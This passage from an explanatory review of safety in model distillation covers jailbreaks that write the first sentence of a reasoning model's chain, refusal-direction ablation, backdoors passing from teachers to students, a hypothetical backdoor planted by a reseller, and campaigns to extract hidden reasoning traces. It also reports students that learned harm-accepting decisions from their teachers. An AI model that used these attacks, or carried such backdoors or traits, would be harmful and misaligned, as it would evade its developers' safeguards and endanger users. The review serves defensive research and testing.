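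Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both students learned these associations from R1. That is plausible, but the openings also differ in meaning, and many reasoning models might respond to that difference. The first describes a request from somebody else, which an assistant might judge, while the second puts the model in the position of the person who wants the answer. Testing the same openings on a model distilled from another teacher would help distinguish these explanations, as would testing them on R1 itself, which the researchers propose.

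They also suggest a broader explanation for the contrast with GPT-OSS-20B. A student trained on a teacher's reasoning learns to produce text that looks like careful thought, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a model for reasoning that leads to good outcomes. A distilled student might therefore write out its deliberation without fully using it to decide what to do. For example, it could spend several paragraphs weighing up a request after its first sentence had already settled the result.

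The evidence for this is thin so far. GPT-OSS-20B is more than twice the size of the R1 student, and OpenAI trained it to reason about safety rules, so either difference could explain its more gradual decisions. The 32 prompts were also those on which the outcome varied most, so they don't represent how the student handles a typical harmful request. Qwen3-8B would be a better comparison because it is the same size as the student and is also distilled, but the sentence-by-sentence comparison didn't include it.

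Alibaba's Qwen team trained Qwen3-8B on text from a much larger Qwen3 model and then with on-policy distillation, and it refused more of the prompts than the R1 students did. So neither small size nor distillation alone explains why the R1 students complied so readily. The teachers, the starting models and the forms of distillation all differed, and we can't tell from these tests which of these differences mattered.

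The sensitivity to openings matters for security because anyone who runs an open model can write the first sentence of its reasoning. This simple jailbreak worked on both small R1 students in the identity theft example. A more technical attack, removing the refusal direction from the activations, raised harmful compliance in all four models. It was less reliable than in chat models that don't reason, and it typically lowered performance on reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

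DeepSeek's model card warns that R1 models sometimes skip their reasoning and recommends forcing them to begin each response with it. An evaluator who follows this recommendation and one who doesn't could report different refusal rates for the same distilled model, which makes safety scores harder to reproduce.

### A vendor's test of political censorship

American companies that distil Chinese models worry about a different trait, political bias. DeepSeek's models often refuse questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre or give answers that favour the Chinese government. In July 2026, CTGT, a San Francisco company that sells distilled models, tested whether its own students had picked this up from DeepSeek V4 Flash. CTGT had built the students from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, including the 120-billion-parameter version, and trained them on financial reasoning.

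*Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a forum post by CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, under the name cgorlla, describes the test. The company wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor. The pairing separates reluctance to discuss Chinese politics from reluctance to discuss atrocities in general. Four language models scored the replies from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with 96 human ratings. On the main political pairs, the teacher's scores differed by 45 points between the Chinese and non-Chinese subjects. Each student's gap was within one point of the gap its starting model had before distillation.

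The starting model is the right comparison, and the result is clear for these students. The theory also predicts this result, for three reasons. The teacher and students didn't share starting weights. The training data contained nothing about Chinese politics, so the censorship had little chance to affect it. And CTGT used a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher corrected the student's reasoning after a mistake, with reverse KL over the next 100 tokens. Reverse KL barely strengthens replies that a student almost never gives, and GPT-OSS presumably had little tendency to repeat Chinese government positions.

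The students may have had too little training to reveal a weak effect. One commenter quoted CTGT's write-up as listing 176 on-policy examples and 181 written completions, whereas a Gemma student that took on a hidden identity from a Qwen teacher had trained on 100,000 examples. It is also unclear how much CTGT's students learned from DeepSeek. The finance scores that Gorlla reports are for the version CTGT released instead, in which GPT-OSS-120B was its own teacher. If the DeepSeek-taught students had changed very little, their unchanged political answers would be unsurprising.

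CTGT has a commercial interest in customers trusting distilled models, although it says the models it sells don't use Chinese ones. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that the test covered one pairing of models, left out prompts that might trigger general safety refusals and didn't establish why the censorship failed to transfer. The headline overstates the result, because the student models were American ones that had no such censorship to undo and didn't acquire it in distillation.

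The result is most relevant to a company that distils a narrow skill into a model from another family. A company that collects a Chinese model's answers to general questions faces a more direct risk, since some of those answers may be openly censored. Gorlla says CTGT next plans to distil a Chinese teacher into a Chinese model such as Qwen. That would test whether a closer relationship between the models matters, but if the teacher is DeepSeek again, the two would probably still not share starting weights.

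## Trials of ways to keep or restore safety

Developers can retrain a student model that turns out to be unsafe, or try to prevent the problem through their choice of teacher, training data or loss function. Researchers have tried all of these, but the results are hard to rank because the models and tests differ. Several trials also count the harmful requests a student answers but not the harmless ones it refuses.

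### Safety training after distillation

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen tried to repair students that had learned from a harm-accepting teacher. They gave three kinds of further training to that teacher's Qwen2.5 and Granite students, and to those of the original Qwen3 model. The first was supervised training on replies to prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. The second used matched prompts for direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. The third applied the same method to invented scenarios like those in ManagerBench, the test of decisions. The table shows how often each student avoided harm in ManagerBench.

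| Student and teacher | No further training | Supervised | General preferences | Targeted preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, original teacher | 45.6% | 3.1% | 52.1% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5, harm-accepting teacher | 31.0% | 3.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% |
| Granite, original teacher | 44.7% | 7.6% | 72.5% | 62.6% |
| Granite, harm-accepting teacher | 28.1% | 4.1% | 65.5% | 55.0% |

Both kinds of preference training made every student more careful. The general kind also improved refusals, while the targeted kind left them about the same. With general training, HarmBench compliance fell from 20.5% to 4.0% in the harm-accepting teacher's Qwen2.5 student. But the teacher's influence remained. General training narrowed the gap between the two Granite students from 16.6 points to 7.0, and the gap between the two Qwen2.5 students only from 14.6 to 12.8. The harm-accepting teacher's Qwen2.5 student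 still avoided harm less often after this training than the other Qwen2.5 student had before any repair.

General preference training barely changed accuracy on science questions, but some of Granite's improvement came from being more cautious in general. When only property was at risk, the student of the harm-accepting teacher pursued its goal in 75% of scenarios, down from 93%.

Supervised training failed badly. Afterward, all four students answered at least 60% of HarmBench's harmful requests, and their accuracy on science questions fell by 13 to 27 points. The cause is unclear. The training replies may have discussed the harmful requests instead of declining them, or the training may have been too strong for the data. The damage to general ability suggests a problem with this recipe, so the result is weak evidence against supervised safety training in general.

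Askin and colleagues had far more success with supervised training. They used bad answers of one kind, such as bad medical advice, to make models misaligned, then fine-tuned those models on good answers from each of their 12 combinations of subject and task. Most of these datasets cut misaligned answers to nearly zero, whichever task had caused the misalignment. Text-only, logit and on-policy distillation from an aligned teacher had a similar effect.

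The two studies applied safety training to models with different histories. Askin and colleagues started with well-behaved chat models and damaged them with a few thousand bad answers, so the repair could restore earlier behavior. They also used good answers written for the same prompts as the bad ones. The students in *Imprinting* already behaved unsafely before distillation. Qwen2.5 avoided harm in 35% of scenarios and Granite in 24%, so undoing everything the teacher had taught them would not have made them careful.

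The two studies also used different measures. Askin and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 out of 100, so the rate of misaligned answers can reach zero while milder differences remain. Tang and Yen compared two students after identical repairs, which can reveal a difference even when both have improved. Neither study tested whether aligned data repairs a student that became misaligned through a teacher's harmless-looking text. Askin and colleagues repaired models that they had trained directly on the bad answers.

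### Safe answers from a larger teacher or from the student itself

Developers can also use distillation to teach refusal. They commonly have a large reasoning model think through harmful requests and decline them, then train the student on that model's output. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, compared this with a method in which the student writes its own safe answers. Before each harmful prompt, they placed an instruction telling the student that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. A safety classifier discarded any unsafe replies, and the student trained on the rest without seeing the instruction. It also trained on its own answers to harmless prompts.

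The argument for this method is that it requires the smallest change to the student. For a given prompt, let p be the distribution of the student's replies, α the probability that one of them passes the classifier, and p⁺ the distribution of those that pass. If r is the distribution of the training replies, all of which pass, then

KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

If half of the student's replies pass, the first term is 0.69, regardless of who writes the training data. The second term is zero only when the training replies match the distribution of the student's own passing replies, so using another model's replies usually increases the total. The refusal instruction also changes the distribution somewhat, so data the student writes itself may not be closer on harmful prompts.

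The next table compares two datasets from larger teachers with self-written data. Each cell gives three percentages: the harmful compliance rate on HarmBench, the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding XSTest requests that the model declined, and the average accuracy on four reasoning tests.

| Safety data | R1 student, 7B | R1 student, 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 / 1.2 / 69.2 | 52.3 / 0.4 / 67.7 | 38.2 / 0.8 / 74.5 |
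| SafeChain, written by R1 | 51.0 / 0.4 / 69.3 | 44.5 / 1.6 / 64.1 | 43.7 / 2.0 / 73.9 |
| STAR-1, written by a larger model | 53.0 / 2.4 / 68.2 | 21.3 / 12.0 / 64.5 | 33.7 / 6.8 / 74.6 |
| Self-written | 40.2 / 0.4 / 69.6 | 27.1 / 1.6 / 67.6 | 9.6 / 2.8 / 77.2 |

Self-written data made all three models safer while barely reducing their reasoning accuracy or increasing over-refusal. STAR-1 made the 8B student safer still, but that student declined 12% of harmless requests and lost 3 points of reasoning accuracy. SafeChain made Qwen3 4B less safe, raising its compliance rate on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, from 8% to 41%. R1 rarely refuses outright, so Qwen3 may have learned from it to discuss dangerous requests it used to refuse.

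Over-refusal can make a method look better than it is. Lee and colleagues also trained models on refusals with a fixed line of reasoning. The 8B R1 student then answered fewer than 1% of StrongREJECT's harmful requests, but it also refused half of the harmless requests it was given.

The main doubt about the self-written data is that Llama Guard 3 both filtered it and judged the students' replies to harmful requests, so some of the improvement may come from learning what that classifier accepts. The method also needs a model that can already reason about harm when told to. That may be why the 8B R1 student, which came from a base model without safety training, still answered 27% of HarmBench requests, while the Qwen3 model of the same size answered 9%.

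A mismatch between models can reduce reasoning accuracy even when they are about the same size. Qwen3 1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy after training on safety data written by the 1.5B R1 student. This fits the formula, which has no term for size.

### The gap that remains after distilling safety reasoning

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested distillation from reasoning teachers in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, using seven teachers and six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each teacher received a written safety policy and a request, then generated reasoning about how the policy applied, followed by a reply. The students trained on the reasoning and replies without the policy.

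Larger teachers wrote fewer harmful replies, but they didn't consistently produce safer students. Smaller teachers did more damage to their students' general ability. Qwen2.5 14B, the largest student, lost about half of its score on general tests when the 1.5B R1 student was its teacher. The training helped against a jailbreak in which another model keeps rewriting the request. That attack's success rate fell from 68% to 18% in Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 88% to 68% in Llama 3.2 1B.

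The students were also inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight replies to each harmful request, the students replied safely more than half the time to many of the requests that had drawn an unsafe reply in a single try. The unsafe replies tended to be closer to what the starting model would have written, and Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behaviour is left over from that model.

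They used this to choose, from eight replies, the one whose activations least resembled the starting model's. In relative terms, this cut harmful compliance by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but it also cut scores by 8% on maths and 11% on general knowledge. Scores probably fell because the activations for ordinary helpful replies also resemble the starting model's, so the measure doesn't pick out only harmful replies. The method also takes roughly eight times as much compute to generate each reply.

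### Harmful aims spread across a long input

A student that refuses openly harmful requests may still miss a harmful aim that it has to infer from separate pieces. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split harmful requests into incomplete fragments, scattered them through long inputs and ended with a neutral question. They tested the original 7B R1 student, a version trained on STAR-1, and a version trained with SafePath, which makes the model begin its reasoning with a safety reminder.

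When a fragment stated the whole request, the original model fulfilled it 28% of the time, and the two safety-trained versions never did. When the model had to infer the aim, the original fulfilled it 66% of the time, the STAR-1 version 45% and the SafePath version 18%. These figures may be too low, because Fu and colleagues counted a reply as unsafe only if their judge gave it the maximum score for harm, so partial help counted as safe.

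It is unclear how much STAR-1 and SafePath reduce a model's usefulness, because the estimates conflict. Fu and colleagues report that the STAR-1 version of the student refused 36% of harmless XSTest requests and the SafePath version refused 41%. Lee and colleagues report 2.4% and 0% for the same methods and student. The two groups may have tested different versions, or their judges may have identified refusals differently.

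### Teachers that score the student's replies

*SafeSteer* uses on-policy distillation, with the student also serving as the teacher. The researchers add the refusal direction to the teacher's activations, which makes it refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. To keep the student from learning to refuse harmless requests, they compare the student's and teacher's probabilities for only 50 tokens that the teacher favours after this change, such as "Sorry", "illegal" and "unethical".

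Training used only 100 harmful prompts. Average harmful compliance over seven benchmarks fell from 2.9% to 0.9% in Qwen3 4B and from 5.3% to 4.1% in Llama 3.2 3B. Average scores on five tests of general ability changed by less than a point in all four models tested. But these models were already fairly safe, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can repair a student that distillation has damaged. The benchmarks also didn't measure how often the students declined harmless requests that sound dangerous, an obvious risk when the teacher refuses everything.

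The result depends heavily on which tokens the researchers select. When they used replies from the unaltered Llama 3 8B to choose the tokens, they got mostly line breaks and other formatting. After the model was trained on those tokens, its compliance on JailbreakBench rose from 1% to 75%.

*Can Native Safety Travel?* aims for safety that survives later fine-tuning. Its teacher, a 1.7-billion-parameter model called SafeLM, learned from web pages that its developers had rewritten to be safer. The student, SmolLM2, was the same size but had ordinary pretraining. The table gives each model's average harmful compliance before and after fine-tuning on maths problems. Every model also had conventional safety training.

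| Source of safety | Before | After | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM's own pretraining | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| Conventional safety training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| On-policy distillation from a conventional teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |
| Logit distillation on SafeLM's text | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| On-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

All the models looked safe before they were fine-tuned on maths, and the two students of SafeLM were almost indistinguishable. The difference between the two appeared only after that fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that a student needs both SafeLM as its teacher and on-policy training. However, their on-policy method used reverse KL and the alternative used forward KL, so the direction of the KL loss may explain part of the difference.

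The benefit was smaller in other model families. After maths training, a Llama 3.2 3B student of SafeLM answered 11.6% of harmful requests, compared with 18.7% for a model with conventional safety training alone. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 11.9% and 16.7%. Deliberate attacks also weakened the protection. When harmful examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning data, SmolLM2's compliance rate was 51% with the distilled safety and 57% without it, and at 20% the advantage disappeared. The ability scores would not reveal over-refusal because they come from knowledge, reasoning and maths questions.

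### Distillation as a cleaning step

Distillation can also remove unwanted behaviour, and early work on image classifiers used it against backdoors. *Neural Attention Distillation* fine-tuned a copy of the backdoored network on a small set of clean pictures to make the teacher. The backdoored network was the student, and it was trained to respond to the same parts of each picture as the teacher's layers did. The student started with the backdoored weights, so training had to overwrite the backdoor.

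A student that starts from random weights has no existing knowledge to overwrite. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) applied this idea to unlearning, which means training a model to stop showing some knowledge or ability. Unlearning often only suppresses the ability, so a little fine-tuning can bring it back. The researchers found that this happened even when they trained a model to imitate another that had never learned the unwanted material. When they instead trained a randomly initialised student on the outputs of an unlearned model, the student copied the visible behaviour and was much slower to relearn what the teacher had suppressed.

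The coverage argument explains why the student's starting weights matter. Suppose a model can write malware but has learned to answer every question about it with nonsense. The ability remains in its weights but hardly affects its outputs, so a student with randomly initialized weights learns almost nothing about it from those outputs. A student that starts from the same pretrained model as the teacher already has the ability and can keep it, however well it copies the nonsense.

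A randomly initialised student, however, must relearn everything else, including grammar. A company with 50,000 prompts and a ready-made 3-billion-parameter model would not have the resources for that. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* proposes a compromise in which random noise is added to the weights of a copy of the unlearned model, and the original unlearned model is then distilled into the copy to repair it. More noise removes more of the hidden ability, but the repair then takes more compute.

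An experiment in *Can Native Safety Travel?* seems to show a method that needs fewer resources. The teacher's training data contained no hazardous biology, while the student, Zephyr 7B, already had some knowledge of it. The student scored 31.3% on a test of that knowledge after distillation, and 32.0% after fine-tuning on maths. A conventional unlearning method gave a lower score at first, 28.1%, but it rose to 36.3% after the same fine-tuning. However, the distilled student lost more of its other abilities, scoring 18% on maths problems compared with 32% for the conventionally unlearned model.

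This was a mild test, though, because maths problems don't teach biology. Someone trying to restore the knowledge would fine-tune on biology texts, and a student model that began with the knowledge might then recover it quickly.

How well distillation removes a backdoor from a language model depends on whether the student learns from the teacher's text or its logits. Mansurov and colleagues found that almost none of their backdoor survived text-only distillation on prompts without the complete trigger, but much of it survived logit distillation on the same prompts. A developer who wants to remove a possible backdoor should therefore train the student on the teacher's text alone, and preferably choose a student that doesn't share the teacher's starting weights.

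### Filtering the data and limiting early drift

A filter can catch visible problems in the data, such as openly harmful answers, stray refusals and mentions of an unwanted trait. If the developer knows a backdoor's trigger, the filter can remove every prompt that contains it. In experiments by Sumit and colleagues, this left the student models with no measurable selectivity. But a filter misses tendencies that show up only as slight patterns in ordinary words. In on-policy distillation, the student can also learn unsafe behavior from an unsafe teacher's scores, even for a reply that the filter approved.

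Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested a measure for the signals that a filter misses. Their teachers had a favourite animal and wrote step-by-step solutions to maths problems. The researchers removed solutions that mentioned the animal or had a wrong final answer, then trained students that started from the same model as the teacher. In addition to the usual cross-entropy, the students had a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

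L = CE + λ × KL(p₀ ‖ q)

Here p₀ and q are the probabilities given by the starting model and the student. The weight λ stayed at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then fell steadily to zero. This kept the student close to the starting model at first and let it change more later.

Averaged over five models, ordinary training on the filtered solutions raised the probability of naming the teacher's animal by 3.3 points. The probability fell slightly in control students, whose teacher had no favourite animal. With the penalty, the average rise was 0.9 points, and students gained 22.2 points in maths instead of 23.0. Most of the transfer occurred in Gemma 3 4B, where the penalty cut the rise from 13.3 points to 4.1. In Llama 3 8B, little transfer occurred even without the penalty, and adding it lowered maths accuracy by 7 points.

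The penalty worked better when it was applied early. In another experiment, a Qwen student learned maths from solutions written in French. After ordinary training, it answered English questions in French 75% of the time on average and reached 59% accuracy in maths. With the early penalty, French answers stayed at the starting model's rate of 5.5%, and maths accuracy was 52%. When the researchers applied the penalty only in the last pass, the student answered in French 39% of the time and its maths accuracy was 42%. A late penalty may have to undo what the student has already learned, including the useful part.

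Yanagisawa and colleagues found that the early penalty worked more consistently than freezing some of the student's layers or paraphrasing the data. But their paraphrasing changed only the instructions around each problem, not the teacher's solution. *Imprinting* reports a stronger test in which other models reworded the answers themselves, and the teacher's influence survived that too.

They also tried to pass on misalignment but could not do so reliably, so the penalty remains untested on safety traits. The penalty might protect refusals that the student already has, because it keeps the student near its starting model. For the same reason, it would not help a base model that never learned to refuse, and it could slow a student's learning of refusals from a safe teacher.

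### Checking the student

A developer could combine the designs of these experiments into a check. Suppose the company has distilled its 70-billion-parameter model into the 3-billion-parameter one and wants to know whether the student picked up anything harmful.

1. Train a control student with the same prompts and settings, but with answers from a model the company trusts. Repeat both kinds of training at least three times, because results can vary widely between runs, as they did in the agent experiments.
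2. Collect harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and tasks in which the model makes decisions or uses tools. Prepare each input with nothing added, with the suspected trigger, and with several arbitrary strings of a similar kind. Try the strings in different positions, and repeat some of the tests with other system prompts and prompt formats.
3. Give the same inputs to the teacher, the starting model, the control student and the distilled student. Judge replies by their meaning instead of searching for fixed phrases, count incoherent replies separately, and have people check a sample from each model.
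4. Fine-tune copies of both students briefly on harmless data and repeat the tests, since safety that looks equal at first may not last equally well.

The company can then compare the student's rates with those of the starting model and the control student. For a suspected trigger, it can combine two comparisons:

B = (S₁ − S₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

S₁ and S₀ are the distilled student's rates of the unwanted behaviour with the trigger and with the arbitrary strings, and C₁ and C₀ are the same rates for the control student. Suppose the distilled student answers 60% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45% with the other strings, while the control student answers 50% and 47%. B is (60 − 45) − (50 − 47), or 12 points. With 300 requests per condition, the standard error is about 6 points if the four rates are treated as independent. A 12-point result would therefore justify a larger test, but would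 not be enough to establish whether the backdoor survived distillation.

The student may have a backdoor even if B is small. If an attacker planted the trigger in the prompts, the control student may learn the backdoor too, and the subtraction will cancel it out. Sumit and colleagues saw this in Llama and Gemma, where control students refused about as often as the distilled ones when the trigger came at the end. The company should also look at S₁ − S₀ alone and run the same inputs through the starting model.

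Without a suspected trigger, the procedure can still find faults that appear on ordinary inputs, such as weakened refusals or a greater willingness to accept harm, but it cannot rule out a backdoor. If a student behaves well on 10,000 ordinary inputs, the company can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.03% of inputs like those. But the company learns almost nothing about inputs that contain a trigger, because the test probably included none.

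The company also cannot try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 10,000 common words contains about 50 million pairs and 167 billion sets of three, even ignoring word order and position. If the company can read the teacher's probabilities, it could look for replies that are unusually likely on ordinary prompts, as the planted refusal was in Mansurov and colleagues' teachers. But it would need to know which replies to look for, and a better-hidden backdoor might not raise their probabilities on ordinary prompts.

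## What the evidence means for open small models trained on frontier outputs

Developers train models on frontier outputs with and without permission. In its *Issue Brief* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, calls distillation authorised when it happens within one company or when an open model's licence allows it. Adversarial distillation usually means collecting a closed model's outputs secretly and against its developer's terms of use. The smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 are authorised copies, but the US government alleges that R1 is itself partly an unauthorised copy of American models.

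### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges, attributing over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mostly sought Claude's coding, tool use and reasoning abilities. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, and such grades can steer a student model's training even if the student never sees Claude's text. The same month, OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026).

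In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning that its models write before they answer. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models to get at the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence.

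OpenAI followed this in November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In its internal test, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need to see it to notice when an agent starts to go wrong.

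The most detailed accusation is a 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and list the models they say several of the companies copied. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

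Some of these details are doubtful. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on their list, came out in February 2025, a month after R1, and GPT-5 came out that August. DeepSeek may have used the later models to update R1 and V3, but the R1 students released in January 2025 cannot have inherited anything from them. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so distilling it would count as authorised under the Frontier Model Forum's definition.

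None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies use too, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they gave no direct evidence of state direction.

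### Whether copies gain abilities without safeguards

Anthropic argues that models copied without permission are "unlikely to retain" its protections against uses such as building bioweapons. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that students keep the teacher's coding ability but learn little or none of its safety training. Neither reports an experiment that tests these claims.

The claim about abilities has good support. In an OpenAI test that O'Shei summarises, researchers trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those that saw the teacher's exact reasoning did better than those that saw only summaries of it. The claim about safeguards is harder to assess because a copied model could lack them for several reasons.

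Many of a closed model's safeguards operate outside the model. Its provider may screen requests, scan replies and ban accounts, and a student copies none of these measures. They can matter a great deal, as DeepSeek's own tests of R1 with and without the company's filter showed. But they are also lost whenever a company publishes a model's weights, even if the model was not distilled from another, so their loss is more a reason to worry about open models in general than about distillation.

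The training data may also contain few refusals. The sample prompt that Anthropic published asks for expert data analysis, and the campaigns concentrated on a few useful skills. Under the coverage argument, answers to such prompts would teach a student almost nothing about when to refuse, but they might still pass on other effects of safety training. In *Imprinting*, the Granite student became more careful about harm after learning from an unaltered Qwen3 model's correct science answers. So the Frontier Model Forum's "little, if any" may be too strong when applied to how a student weighs harm, although nobody ran that experiment on Claude or GPT.

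A developer copying a teacher model can prompt it for behaviour it doesn't normally show. Anthropic observed DeepSeek asking Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid censored subjects. A student trained on those replies would learn DeepSeek's preferences from text that Claude wrote.

Training can also erode refusals that a student already has. This explanation has the most direct support from controlled experiments, in which chat models lost refusals after training on harmless instructions, often about as much without a teacher as with one. It applies only to students that already refuse, so it fits a company that fine-tunes a released chat model better than it fits a laboratory that trains its own base model and adds copied data before any safety training.

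Finally, the developer may not do enough safety training afterwards. That depends on budget and priorities, so distillation experiments can't show how often it happens. Tests of released models give some indication. R1 did about as well as Meta's Llama 3.3 on AIR-Bench, which doesn't suggest that it lacks safeguards altogether. But R1 was much more willing to help with cyberattacks, one of the dangers Anthropic emphasises.

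None of these results tests the claim as a whole. Researchers could test it by training one copy of a base model on a frontier model's answers and another on comparable answers written by people, then giving both the same safety training. Comparing their refusals would show whether training on the frontier model's answers makes a model harder to protect.

### What open developers can add, and who benefits from the claim

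Open developers can add safety training themselves, and some do. China Unicom made safety-tuned versions of all six R1 students. In *THINKSAFE*, a small Qwen3 model became much safer after training on safe answers it had written itself. An open developer therefore doesn't need a frontier company's refusals to make a small model safer. The protection may not last, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model again, but that is also true of open models that weren't trained on a closed model's outputs.

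Contributors to Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, support the claim with an economic argument that Chinese laboratories gain frontier capabilities without paying the computing, engineering and safety costs behind them. A company that copies to save money may well economise on safety too. But it could also spend the savings on safety training, so the argument is a reason to test the copied models and doesn't establish whether they are unsafe.

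The main accusers have a commercial interest in stopping the copying. Anthropic sells access to Claude, and in its report it also argues for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls copying a national security problem because it could help China just as AI begins to speed up AI research. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American developers themselves face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations over their training data. The Chinese government has an equally clear interest in denying that its companies depend on American models.

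The accusers don't always mean the same thing by safeguards. Anthropic worries about weapons and cyberattacks. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios also warned about losing guardrails that keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". A student model could keep refusing to help with weapons while giving politically slanted answers, or the reverse.

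The accusations could be true despite these interests. The claim about safeguards should be easier to check than the campaign figures, because outsiders can download many of the copied models and test their refusals but can't inspect the account records behind the figures.

### Three common arrangements

The risks depend on which teacher a developer uses and how much of its output the student receives. The table applies the experimental results to three common arrangements. "Tested" means researchers observed the effect in a similar arrangement, usually with models under 15 billion parameters. "Inferred" means the entry extends their results to conditions they did not test.

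| Possible inheritance | Closed model's text, unrelated student | Open teacher's probabilities | Larger model from the same maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | Unlikely with a few thousand examples, uncertain with millions (inferred) | Can transfer, even between families (tested) | Can transfer through probabilities (tested) |
| Broad traits | Partial transfer (tested with open teachers) | Partial transfer, probably stronger with shared starting weights (inferred) | Substantial transfer likely (inferred) |
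| Refusals | Can weaken in a chat model (tested) | Can weaken or improve, depending on the prompts and teacher (tested) | Depend mainly on the maker's safety data (inferred) |

Suppose a company buys answers to 50,000 prompts from a closed model and trains an unrelated 3-billion-parameter student on them. In Mansurov and colleagues' experiments, almost none of the backdoor passed to students trained only on the teacher's text. Those students came from the teacher's own family, so an unrelated student should be safer still. But the experiments used only about 3,000 everyday prompts, and MiniMax's alleged distillation campaign was more than 4,000 times as large. Dubiński and colleagues did pass on a backdoor through 4.5 million text samples when the student shared its teacher's starting model. Mansurov and colleagues' result may therefore hold for this company but not for a laboratory that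 collects data on the scale alleged for MiniMax.

Getting a model's outputs through a reseller creates another risk. The US agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations", which resell access to closed models. A dishonest reseller could plant a backdoor in the student by changing the teacher's reply whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. In Sumit and colleagues' experiments, a small share of triggered examples was enough to create a backdoor in some students. The reseller attack is hypothetical, but checking the teacher would not reveal it, because the teacher itself would be unaltered.

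The provider may also subtly alter its replies to suspected copiers, as the agencies recommend. According to SecureWorld, this could mean giving shallower reasoning or using a different style, without telling the customer. A customer wrongly suspected of copying could then train a student on worse answers and not know why it performs badly. It is unclear whether the altered replies would also affect the student's refusals.

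Broad traits are more likely than backdoors to pass from teacher to student through ordinary text. In *Imprinting*, changing the Qwen3 teacher's attitude to harm affected all three students, but the Mistral teachers had little effect on Granite, so the size of the effect is hard to predict for a new teacher-student pair. Training on a careful frontier model's outputs might make an unrelated student more careful in its decisions but also weaken its refusals.

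The closest test of refusals used o1-mini's replies to train open chat models. The Gemma 2 student became much less safe, although o1-mini itself rarely answered harmful requests. A developer doing similar training should therefore measure refusals again afterward, even if both models were safe beforehand.

Copying may also make the teacher easier to attack. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* found that jailbreaks that worked on a student became more likely to work on its teacher after distillation. An attacker could search for jailbreaks on a copy, where the provider can't monitor the attempts, then try the best ones on the closed model. The experiment used open teachers and several thousand refusals, so it is unclear how well this would work against a frontier model.

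A developer who downloads an open-weight teacher can train on its probabilities, which makes backdoors a more serious concern. Anyone can modify an open model and publish the result under a similar name. De Muri and colleagues' French backdoor passed even from a Llama 2 teacher to a Mistral student. The developer can reduce this risk by downloading the weights from the original publisher or by training on text alone. Neither choice helps if the original model contains the backdoor and the student's own data contains its trigger.

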